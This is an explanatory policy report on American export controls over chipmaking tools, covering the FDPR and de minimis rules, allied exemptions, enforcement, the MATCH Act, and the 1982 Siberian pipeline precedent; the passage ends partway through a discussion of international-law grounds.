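# Allied Resistance to American Export Rules on Chipmaking Tools, and What It Does to Coalitions

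## Who makes chipmaking tools, and why can no country control them alone?

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank silicon discs into computer chips. A handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make nearly all of the advanced ones, and they depend on German companies for some of the parts. These four countries are the main supplier states. The United States wants all of them to keep the best tools out of China, because advanced AI runs on chips that China cannot make well without foreign machines. When allies restrict less than the United States wants, it sometimes claims the right to regulate what foreign firms sell from other countries. Allied governments often object to these extraterritorial controls, even when they share the aim.

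The current example is a US bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced on April 2, 2026. Under that first version, allies would have had 150 days to show progress towards matching American controls before US rules applied directly to their firms, as the think tank CNAS explained in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). In early December 2026, the bill was in the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill.

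### From wafer to chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer. ASML, the Dutch company that leads in lithography (the printing step), describes the cycle in its *Strategic report* for 2025. For each layer, the fab deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and baking and developing fix it there. Reactive gases then etch away the excess film, and the fab strips off the remaining photoresist before starting the next layer. Throughout the process, the fab uses inspection and metrology (measuring) tools to find defects and check that the layers line up. The full process involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

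A fab needs every kind of tool in this cycle, and no country leads in all of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of 2024 sales from data the companies report to a market-research firm.

| Tool | What it does | Main firms | Country shares, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
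| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etch | Carves the pattern with gases | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between layers | Applied Materials | US 60% |

Estimates of a single firm's market share vary with what the analyst counts. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives ASML about 83% of the lithography market, while TrendForce (2025) gives it 94% for 2024. KLA of California leads in inspection and metrology. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts its 2025 share at 73.8%, whereas the Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, uses 60%. Investment researchers at Envalith credit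 Tokyo Electron with 91% of 2025 sales of coater/developers, the machines that lithography needs to spread the photoresist and later develop it.

Five firms (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) together hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. That figure comes from *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former US official who worked on the export controls and wants them tightened. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same firms as the top five suppliers in both 2024 and 2025.

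### EUV and immersion DUV

Lithography gets most of the political attention, and a short formula explains why. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ stands for everything else the chipmaker can optimise. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures give finer patterns.

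The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an aperture of 0.33 in the standard model and 0.55 in the newest. Wavelength divided by aperture is 143 for immersion DUV and 41 for standard EUV, so at the same k₁, standard EUV prints features about three and a half times finer in a single exposure.

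A fab without EUV can close part of the gap by multiple patterning: it splits one dense pattern across several masks and exposes the same layer several times. This works, but every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer good chips come off each wafer. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, notes wide reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used DUV machines to develop the "7-nanometre" chips in Huawei's phones. (The number is the name of a manufacturing generation, or node. Smaller means newer.)

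ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It shipped 48 of them in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware. No EUV machine has ever gone to China, but *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that China bought most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Nikon also makes immersion machines, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. Canon makes only older types of lithography machines.

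### Whose parts are inside

A firm that sells chipmaking tools can depend on suppliers in other countries. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML makes about 15% of them, according to TrendForce; it buys the rest from over 5,000 suppliers. Two German companies are especially hard to replace. Trumpf builds the laser, which in McGuire's description hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Zeiss makes the mirrors that carry the light to the wafer, which are so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest flaw would be less than two centimetres high.

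American technology also goes into ASML's machines. EUV began in American national laboratories, and Intel largely paid for its development, as CSET recounts in a study. ASML's light-source business, Cymer, is in San Diego. McGuire argues that the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on components that only American firms make.

Several governments share control over a single machine. The Dutch government decides whether a finished EUV system may leave the Netherlands, but Germany or the United States could in principle stop ASML from finishing it. American companies face more competition in subsystems. McGuire points out that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers, and that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing vendors' versions. So a Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can often turn to a Japanese one.

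### Why a tool needs its maker for life

Fabs run their machines around the clock for decades. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Servicing keeps them running. It includes installation, repair, calibration, spare parts, software updates, and upgrades that can make an old machine better than it was when sold. In 2025, ASML upgraded some EUV systems in customers' fabs to its latest full specification of 220 wafers an hour. That year, €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines it had already delivered.

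If a government bans new sales but permits servicing, the machines already installed keep running and may even improve. McGuire judges that China probably could not keep its DUV machines going without ASML's engineers. Nobody has tested this at scale, and Chinese fabs would have some defences. In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce mentions stockpiles of spare parts and third-party repair firms, but doubts that outsiders could fully replace the original maker's precision parts, proprietary software and process settings. Cutting off servicing would more likely reduce output and quality over months or years than stop production suddenly.

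### What the tools have to do with AI

Training and running advanced AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. VerWey writes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of the most advanced AI chips contain parts made with EUV. A country without the tools can buy chips abroad, which makes it dependent on whoever licenses their export, or it can make fewer and weaker chips on older equipment. China does both. In November 2025, McGuire wrote that China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one, and that China could not yet mass-produce anything better than the 7-nanometre generation.

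CNAS also argues that restricting tools limits what China can make in the future, whereas restricting chips limits what it has today. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a shipment of smuggled chips gives its buyer a temporary stock. A lithography machine keeps producing new chips for decades. Tools also account for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire's figures.

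### Licences and lists

Governments control exports mostly through licences. A firm that wants to export an item on an official list must first ask permission. Licensing officers may grant the request, attach conditions or refuse. If they have been instructed to refuse, lawyers call this a policy of denial.

A country-wide control requires a licence to export an item to any buyer in a given country. An end-user control applies only to named buyers or facilities. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, on which the US Department of Commerce names foreign organisations that need a licence for specified exports. Country-wide controls are simple to apply, but they also affect fabs that make ordinary chips for cars and washing machines. End-user controls spare those fabs, but a listed company can evade them by ordering through an affiliate. McGuire describes unlisted fabs tied to Huawei,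 some of them across the street from listed ones. Listed companies can also still receive tools under licence. Commerce listed SMIC in 2020 under a permissive licensing policy and went on granting licences for tools, as the House Select Committee on the CCP found.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural place to agree on common lists. This group of 42 states has coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) since 1996. All four supplier states are members, but China is not. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, which is also a member, can block any addition to the list. The lists are also not binding, and each member writes its own law and issues its own licences.

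How far a government may go beyond Wassenaar is disputed. ASML's report describes Dutch national controls on immersion DUV machines and, from January 15, 2025, on certain inspection and metrology systems. In November 2025 the European Union copied some of these controls into its common list. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, CSIS's critical analysis of the MATCH Act, therefore overstates the limits on the Netherlands when it asserts that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control items that Wassenaar does not cover. CSIS is more convincing when it argues that, even with a common list, each EU member state decides on licences and enforces them itself. The EU therefore cannot deliver an agreement on tools without the Dutch and German governments.

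### What happens when one supplier stops

Suppose Chinese fabs buy 100 etching machines a year from three foreign firms, each from a different country. Firm A sells 50, firm B 30 and firm C 20. A's government then forbids it to sell to them. In the first year B and C build only 25 extra machines, so the fabs receive 75 and delay some expansion. By the third year B and C have enlarged their factories and the fabs get all 100 again. A has lost half the market, and its government has delayed some of the fabs' expansion by a year or two.

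This is backfilling, in which a foreign rival takes the sales that a controlled firm has to give up. The example also shows that a partial coalition is unstable, because each country that joins raises the reward for staying out. If A's government persuades B's to join the ban, C, which once had 20 orders, can hope for all 100. CNAS makes the same point about real governments, none of which wants to be first to cut its firms off from the Chinese market.

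The extent of backfilling is harder to determine than the rhetoric on either side implies. McGuire cites the House committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from Chinese buyers closed to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Part of that increase is surely backfilling, since Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. But ASML's main product is lithography machines, which no American firm makes. Its growth with those buyers shows that allied rules were looser, but doesn't show that it took sales from American competitors.

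Chinese firms can fill gaps too. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 they raised their share of the world deposition market from 2% to 7% and gained nine percentage points in dry etch, but almost nothing in lithography. CSET cautions that market share lags behind technical progress, so these numbers may understate what Chinese toolmakers can do now. Still, McGuire estimated in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004.

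The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines has held so well because no rival company could backfill, or make the blocked sales itself. For most other tools, a ban needs at least two governments, and often three. The United States can also use the American technology in foreign competitors' machines to restrict their sales. If a foreign company's etcher contains a part made only in the United States, or chips made with American equipment, the US government can try to forbid its sale too. The foreign direct product rule applies based on the use of American technology in production, while the de minimis rule applies based on the share of American content in the finished product.

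## How can American export rules bind a company in another country?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, cover every American-made item anywhere in the world. If a Dutch company buys a vacuum pump from a factory in Ohio and later sells it to a fab in Shanghai, BIS treats the second sale as a "reexport" and claims the same authority over it as over the first.

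A foreign company needs American permission only if the item falls under BIS's jurisdiction (is "subject to the EAR") and another part of the regulations requires a licence for that item, buyer or destination. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns exporters not to confuse these two conditions. The distinction matters to allies because their main exemption from the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) removes the licence requirement but not BIS's jurisdiction.

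The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control a foreign-made machine, such as one built in the Netherlands, under either of two rules. The de minimis rule depends on how much American content the machine contains, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on whether American technology was used to produce it. A separate rule restricts what Americans may do abroad.

### Counting American content

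Under the de minimis rule, the exporter calculates what share of a foreign-made item's value comes from controlled American content. For most destinations, including China, the item normally stays outside BIS's jurisdiction if that share is 25% or less. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

Many American parts don't count toward a machine's American share. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content, broadly, as American items that would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the machine's final destination. An ordinary American bracket that anyone may ship to China therefore doesn't count if the machine is going there. The same machine can have a higher American share when it is shipped to China than when it is shipped to India. BIS can also raise the share by adding one of the machine's American parts to the control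 list.

A manufacturer can avoid the 25% rule by replacing American parts until their share is low enough. BIS can prevent this by setting the threshold at zero, as it has for certain immersion DUV machines intended for advanced chip production. Under an equivalence exemption, the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has put such equipment on its own control list. According to a footnote to the regulation, Japan did so on July 23, 2023, and the Netherlands on September 9, 2024.

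### How the FDPR grew

The traditional version of the FDPR, which is still in force, is narrow. The American technology used to make an item has to be sensitive enough that BIS releases it only if the recipient gives a written assurance. The item must be on the control list for national security reasons, and it must be going to one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The rule also covers products of a factory that was itself made with such technology. Most ordinary commercial electronics fall outside the rule.

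BIS went much further in 2020 to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but foreign foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) could keep supplying it. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so BIS widened the rule again, effective August 17, 2020 (BIS, 2022).

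The August version combined a broad technology test with a narrow buyer test. The technology test counted even fairly ordinary American technology for electronics, computing and telecoms. It also covered anything made in a plant if a "major component" of the plant was the product of such technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American etcher on a Taiwanese production line was enough to meet the test. But the rule applied only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei or one of its listed affiliates was a party to the deal or would use the item in its own products.

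BIS then reused this design. It announced versions for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2022 it added versions for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China. By October 2026 the regulations contained 11 types of FDPR, by the count of Timewell (2026), a Japanese website. These types cover different items, destinations and buyers, so saying that "the FDPR applies" means little without specifying which one.

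### The chip-tool rule of December 2, 2024

The Huawei test works well for chips, which are made in fabs full of American equipment. It works less well for chipmaking tools, because a lithography machine, for example, is put together in an assembly hall where American equipment may not be essential. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reported that Chinese buyers were still purchasing foreign tools that depended on American technology, either in their production or in their components, and created two new FDPRs to cover those tools.

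| | Equipment FDPR | Footnote 5 FDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Country-wide control | End-user control |
| Buyers | Anyone in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China | Companies with a "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List |
| Tools | A list of the most sensitive tools, including certain etching, deposition and lithography machines | A wider range of other chipmaking tools, with some specially designed parts |
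| Seller's knowledge | Knows, or has reason to know, that the tool is going there | Knows, or has reason to know, that a marked company is a party to the deal or will use the item in equipment it makes or buys |

Both rules also require a link to American technology, and any one of three links is enough:

- The tool is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The tool comes from a plant outside the United States that is, or has a major component that is, the direct product of such technology.
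- The tool contains something that comes from a plant of that kind.

A foreign-made machine can meet the test because of one chip inside it. Suppose an American company designs an etcher, a Taiwanese foundry uses it to make a cheap controller chip, and a Dutch toolmaker puts that chip in a machine. The machine meets the test because it contains a product of a plant whose essential equipment came from American technology. The chip doesn't have to be American, advanced or expensive. The test also covers assembly, testing and packaging, so a chip can qualify because of an American machine used only after the wafer was finished.

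No toolmaker could easily trace every chip in a machine with 100,000 components, but BIS has made tracing largely unnecessary. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in fabs that it could presume any chip had passed through at least one. Its guidance therefore treats a single chip in a covered tool as a "red flag" that the seller must resolve before shipping. A seller could in principle do so by proving that American equipment had touched none of its chips, but hardly any modern machine could pass that test.

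BIS also removed the de minimis threshold for the same tools and destinations, but only if the tool contains an American-origin chip of a type on the control list. A tool with American valves but no American chip would still get the 25% allowance, though the FDPR would probably cover it anyway.

The Footnote 5 rule began with few targets. On the day it issued the rule, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, but it applied the footnote to only nine of them and to seven existing entries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). By August 2026 the rule also covered buyers at any plant in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM (working memory) chips, whether or not the buyer is on the list, so a new shell company running an advanced fab no longer escapes it.

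BIS normally reviews licence applications for sales to footnote 5 buyers case by case, instead of presuming refusal, when a foreign product that does the same job is not subject to the licence requirement. It makes this concession because foreign suppliers could otherwise fill the blocked orders, a practice known as backfilling.

### Who is exempt

Under the equipment FDPR, a seller needs no American licence if it ships from a country on an exemption list, or from any other country that has put equivalent controls on the same tools. Neither exemption applies to a seller whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

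BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 exempt countries: the three supplier states outside the United States (the Netherlands, Japan and Germany), Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, and every other EU member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list.

BIS said it chose these governments because they belong to multilateral export-control groups such as Wassenaar and have the legal authority to control the key tools. Membership can't fully explain the list, since South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar but was left off. The list also reflects the talks Washington had been holding with the Netherlands and Japan.

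The Footnote 5 rule treats unlisted countries differently. As BIS wrote it in December 2024, a shipment from South Korea needed an American licence only for one class of tool, which includes some immersion lithography machines, and only if South Korea had no equivalent control. A Singaporean or Malaysian toolmaker shipping from its own country needed a licence for every tool the rule covers.

Companies from exempt countries are not exempt everywhere. The exemption under the equipment FDPR depends on where the exporting company is located, so a Dutch toolmaker's subsidiary in Singapore cannot rely on the Netherlands' place on the list. Under the Footnote 5 rule, a Dutch or Japanese company shipping from Singapore also needs a licence for the class of tool that includes immersion machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology,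 interprets this as an implicit bargain in which the Dutch and Japanese governments let Washington use the FDPR to stop smuggling through other countries, where their own enforcement is weak.

The exemption also applies only to the chip-tool rules. Timewell notes that the Huawei rule, the similar Entity List rule known as Footnote 4, and the advanced computing rule do not exempt shipments from Japan. A Japanese company can therefore be exempt when it sells to one Chinese fab but covered when it sells to Huawei.

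### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a $60 million machine to a fab in China. The machine is on the equipment FDPR's list, and $9 million of its value is controlled American content, including one American-made chip.

| Rule | Applied to this machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis at 25% | $9 million ÷ $60 million = 15% | Outside US jurisdiction |
| De minimis at zero | The machine contains a controlled American chip | Inside |
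| FDPR | The machine contains at least one chip from a fab with American equipment | Inside |
| Equivalence exemption | The seller ships from the Netherlands and has no Chinese parent | No US licence needed |

The company could try to avoid the rules by replacing all $9 million of American content with Japanese and German parts. The American share would then fall to zero, and neither de minimis test would apply. The FDPR would still apply, because the replacement parts would also contain chips. To avoid it, the company would have to find chips made without any American equipment for every controller, sensor and power supply in the machine.

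The sale needs no American licence only because the Netherlands is exempt. The exemption cancels the zero-threshold claim completely, but the machine remains subject to the EAR under the FDPR. The Dutch company must still obtain any licence that Dutch law requires. If BIS removed the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries and did not accept Dutch controls as equivalent, the next identical machine would need an American licence too. BIS could make that change with a short amendment and no new legal theory. The MATCH Act would use this remaining jurisdiction against countries that miss its deadline.

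### People, parts and software keys

Even if a machine contains no American technology, BIS can still regulate the Americans who handle it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced this kind of restriction for Chinese chipmaking, and it took effect for US persons on October 12, 2022. "US persons" covers American citizens and permanent residents as well as American companies.

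The current version of *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), bars US persons from shipping, delivering or servicing an item without a licence if they know it will help make chips at a Chinese-owned plant that produces advanced ones. This applies even to items that are not subject to the EAR. The ban also covers authorising such a shipment, but not clerical work such as preparing the invoice. For the most sensitive tools, the ban on shipping applies whoever the buyer in China is. BIS presumes it will refuse most licence applications, though it is again more lenient where an unrestricted product does the same job.

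The rule has a large exception for individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of the partner countries on two BIS lists, provided that no Chinese company holds a majority stake. The Netherlands and Japan are among those partners, so an American engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron may do work that the rule would prohibit at a Chinese toolmaker. American companies themselves remain bound by the rule.

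This exception leaves a gap in servicing. The EAR mostly govern machines, parts, software and technical information. They cover a foreign engineer's work only in special cases, such as when a BIS order forbids it or when the engineer knowingly services an illegally exported machine. If a Dutch technician recalibrates a lawfully sold Dutch machine in a Chinese fab without using any controlled American item, US law generally does not apply. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service advanced tools in Chinese fabs, while American toolmakers are not allowed to.

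BIS has more control over the American goods that a service visit may require. American-made spare parts and the licence keys that unlock American software remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Since December 2024, the regulations have classified a key the same way as the software or hardware it opens. If BIS puts a fab on the Entity List after the fab has bought a machine, renewing the key can require a licence even though the original sale did not.

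The rules also restrict parts for China's own toolmakers. An American supplier needs a licence to sell a controlled part for use in developing or producing certain chipmaking tools if the company doing that work has its headquarters in China. BIS clarified in December 2024 that the requirement can also apply when another manufacturer first builds the part into a foreign-made subsystem, for example when an American valve goes to China inside a German gas system.

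### Punishing a foreign company

BIS can fine a foreign company that breaks these rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Congress passed it, allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For the $60 million machine, the maximum would be $120 million. That is a serious penalty, but it is small relative to ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

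Losing access to American supplies would hurt more. A denial order bars a company from taking part in any trade in items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying it with them. In April 2018 BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which announced within weeks that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order that July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that its American suppliers need licences. ChinaTalk also lists asset seizure as a possible penalty.

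BIS can notify a single company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under the FDPR and need a licence, without first publishing a new rule. The notice can be oral, as long as a written version follows within two working days.

These powers are easier to use against companies with a presence in the United States. In 2023 Seagate, a hard-drive maker run from California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Seagate had managers, offices and bank accounts in the United States, which made a penalty easier to enforce. A company with no business there has less to lose from a fine, although it may still need American parts.

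ASML is vulnerable in theory because it makes EUV light sources in San Diego. But a denial order would also stop it from supplying the machines that TSMC and Intel need to produce America's own AI chips. The most severe penalty is therefore the least credible one against ASML, the most important company. The threat is more believable against a toolmaker with several competitors, or if Washington restricts one kind of part instead of all trade. ChinaTalk doubts that the United States would seize allies' assets, and expects the administration to enforce a new FDPR on servicing only as far as it must.

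The rules are also hard to enforce because most of them depend on what the seller knew or should have known, and the records are often abroad. BIS may investigate in other countries, but under its own regulations, officials are supposed to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. An ally that objects to the rule has little reason to help. A company can also face conflicting orders, since under the EAR, obeying either American or foreign law does not excuse breaking the other.

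The red flags that BIS published in December 2024 indicate what evasion it expects. One is an ordinary fab ordering a machine designed for advanced chips. Another is a distributor with no factory ordering a tool that the supplier would normally install for the final user. A third is a new customer that has the same technical leaders as a company on the Entity List and asks for the same service. A fourth is a supposedly ordinary plant that is physically connected to an advanced one. Each requires the seller to investigate its own customer, often at the risk of losing the sale.

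BIS sometimes chooses not to enforce its own rules. The regulations still contain an FDPR for the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), which came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. It is still extending controls in other areas. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements, in force since November 19, 2026, for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

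### The suspended Affiliates Rule

On September 30, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% rule, to stop companies on the Entity List from ordering through affiliates. It automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30% of a fab and another owns 25%, the rule covers the fab, although neither has a majority.

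The rule also extended the FDPR. The Footnote 5 rule would apply to the fab even if only one of those two owners had a footnote 5 mark. Toolmakers would have had to find out who owned their customers, as well as check the customers' names against a list. For exporters in countries without an exemption, many more sales could have required an American license.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027, without giving a policy reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. The timing supports this, since China extended its own suspension of measures against 11 American entities for two months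 from November 10, 2026. *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes China's decision to an agreement reached in trade talks in September.

In early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule remained in the regulations but had no effect. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese chipmaker could still buy tools that its parent could not, unless another control covered its plant or the tool.

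## What happened when Washington tried this before chips?

For most of the Cold War, the United States restricted Western exports mainly by agreement with its allies. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods that members would withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty. Members decided by consensus, and each government then wrote and enforced its own law. A government that wanted to allow a listed sale asked the others for an exception, which any of them could block.

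CoCom's control over exports depended a lot on what each government chose to submit. In late 1981, France approved the sale of electronic systems to control gas flow in a new Soviet pipeline. French officials had debated the sale for six months and changed the order to keep certain computer technology from the Soviets. They didn't refer the sale to CoCom because they considered it non-strategic, according to Hardt and Gold's *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982), a briefing for the US Congress.

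CoCom's members enforced its export control lists unevenly, but the committee lasted until March 31, 1994. It had two advantages over its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement: Moscow had no vote, and members could veto one another's exceptions. Even CoCom would find chip tools harder to control, because its members never depended on Soviet customers as heavily as toolmakers depend on Chinese ones.

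### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

CoCom was of little use when the allies disagreed about what was strategic. The Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe. European firms would supply most of the compressors, and European banks would lend the money. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas, and that Moscow would spend the earnings on Western technology with military uses. European governments wanted an alternative to OPEC oil, and their engineering firms badly needed the orders.

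After Poland's rulers declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric (GE) lost a licence to export $175 million of rotors and other parts that British, Italian and German manufacturers needed for compressor stations on the Soviet gas pipeline. But the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique could make the same rotors under a GE patent licence. It was the only European licensee equipped to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

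Commerce Department specialists believed the controls had to cover foreign subsidiaries and some foreign-made products to block or delay the pipeline, according to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, a paper in the CIA's archive. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the controls to both.

The extension covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was incorporated and whether or not its goods had American content. It also covered independent foreign companies if their equipment derived from American technical data, or came from a plant based on such data, and one of three further conditions applied:

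- The United States had required a written assurance when the data were exported.
- An American company had licensed the data or received royalties for them.
- The foreign company had promised in a contract to follow American export rules.

This was an early foreign direct product rule, and it was retroactive. Companies had to break binding contracts with the Soviet Union and would owe damages for doing so, as Cogswell explains in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (1984). Some had asked the American authorities for clearance before signing and received it, according to Rizor's *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (1989).

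On June 30 Britain's trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to declare that the American rules were damaging British trade. In early August he ordered four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown Engineering, to honour their Soviet contracts. Two British subsidiaries of American corporations received similar instructions in September.

France went further and ordered Dresser France to fulfil its contract after the company's parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas, had told it to stop work on 21 compressors. The French government used a 1959 law that let it requisition a company's services for the needs of the country. West Germany and Italy had no comparable laws, so they encouraged their companies to ignore Washington.

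On August 26 a Soviet ship left France with the first three compressors. Two hours later the Commerce Department asked for an order denying Dresser France all access to American exports, and received it the same day. Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984) lists the orders that followed.

| Date of US order, 1982 | Companies | What they had shipped |
|---|---|---|
| August 26 | Dresser France and Creusot-Loire (France) | 3 compressors |
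| September 4 | Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 2 gas turbines |
| September 9 | John Brown Engineering (Britain) | 6 gas turbines |
| October 5 | AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann (West Germany) | 2 gas turbines |

On August 31, four senior officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. Twelve days after the first order, Commerce narrowed Dresser France's ban to oil and gas items, and it imposed only this narrower ban on the British, Italian and German firms from the start. Washington was evidently unwilling to cut large European manufacturers off from all American goods over a pipeline.

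Reagan lifted the December and June measures on November 13, less than five months after the extension. He presented the decision as part of a wider understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. Ruys and Ryngaert, legal scholars who reviewed the dispute in *Secondary Sanctions* (2020), attribute the decision to the uproar in Europe. Both accounts can be true, because the allies had little reason to discuss a common policy while their own firms were under American sanctions.

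The defiance was politically effective, but it had not yet proved that Europe could complete the orders alone. The four shipments carried 13 machines, and AEG-Kanis had sent only two of the 47 turbines it had contracted to build. GE had also delivered some rotor parts before the ban. Completing the orders would have required many more rotors from Alsthom, and the dispute ended before anyone learned whether Alsthom would risk its relationship with GE to make them.

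The embargo did not do much to the Soviet Union either. The administration predicted that it would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate that a significant delay was unlikely, because Soviet engineers could combine the available European turbines with smaller Soviet ones. By September, Soviet officials were reporting that a Leningrad factory had assembled its first large turbine. Rizor quotes a verdict that the controls were "perhaps the least effective and most costly controls" in American history. In August, the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) had defended them because it considered the Soviet economy extremely vulnerable to Western trade sanctions. But the controls could hardly exploit that vulnerability, because Western governments ordered their own firms to ignore them.

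Washington has two advantages with chip tools that it lacked with the pipeline. In 1982 the allies wanted the pipeline built, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict some tool sales to China. The equipment is also harder to replace. Soviet engineers could replace one big turbine with several small ones and redesign the compressor station. A Chinese fab can similarly use multiple patterning in place of EUV, but it still needs imported immersion machines.

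### What the courts decided

Companies caught between two governments sometimes went to court. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the Fruehauf Corporation to stop its French subsidiary from supplying equipment for trucks bound for China. The French truck maker that had placed the order threatened to claim damages that would have ruined the subsidiary and put more than 600 people out of work. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and a French court appointed an administrator for three months to carry out the contract. The Treasury then dropped the matter, reasoning that the American parent had lost control of the subsidiary.

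In 1982 the argument moved to international law, which limits when a state may make rules for conduct abroad. States generally accept two grounds for making rules. The territoriality principle lets a state regulate people and property on its own soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Two other grounds are more controversial. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security or the working of its government. The effects doctrine covers acts abroad with direct, foreseeable and substantial effects inside the state.

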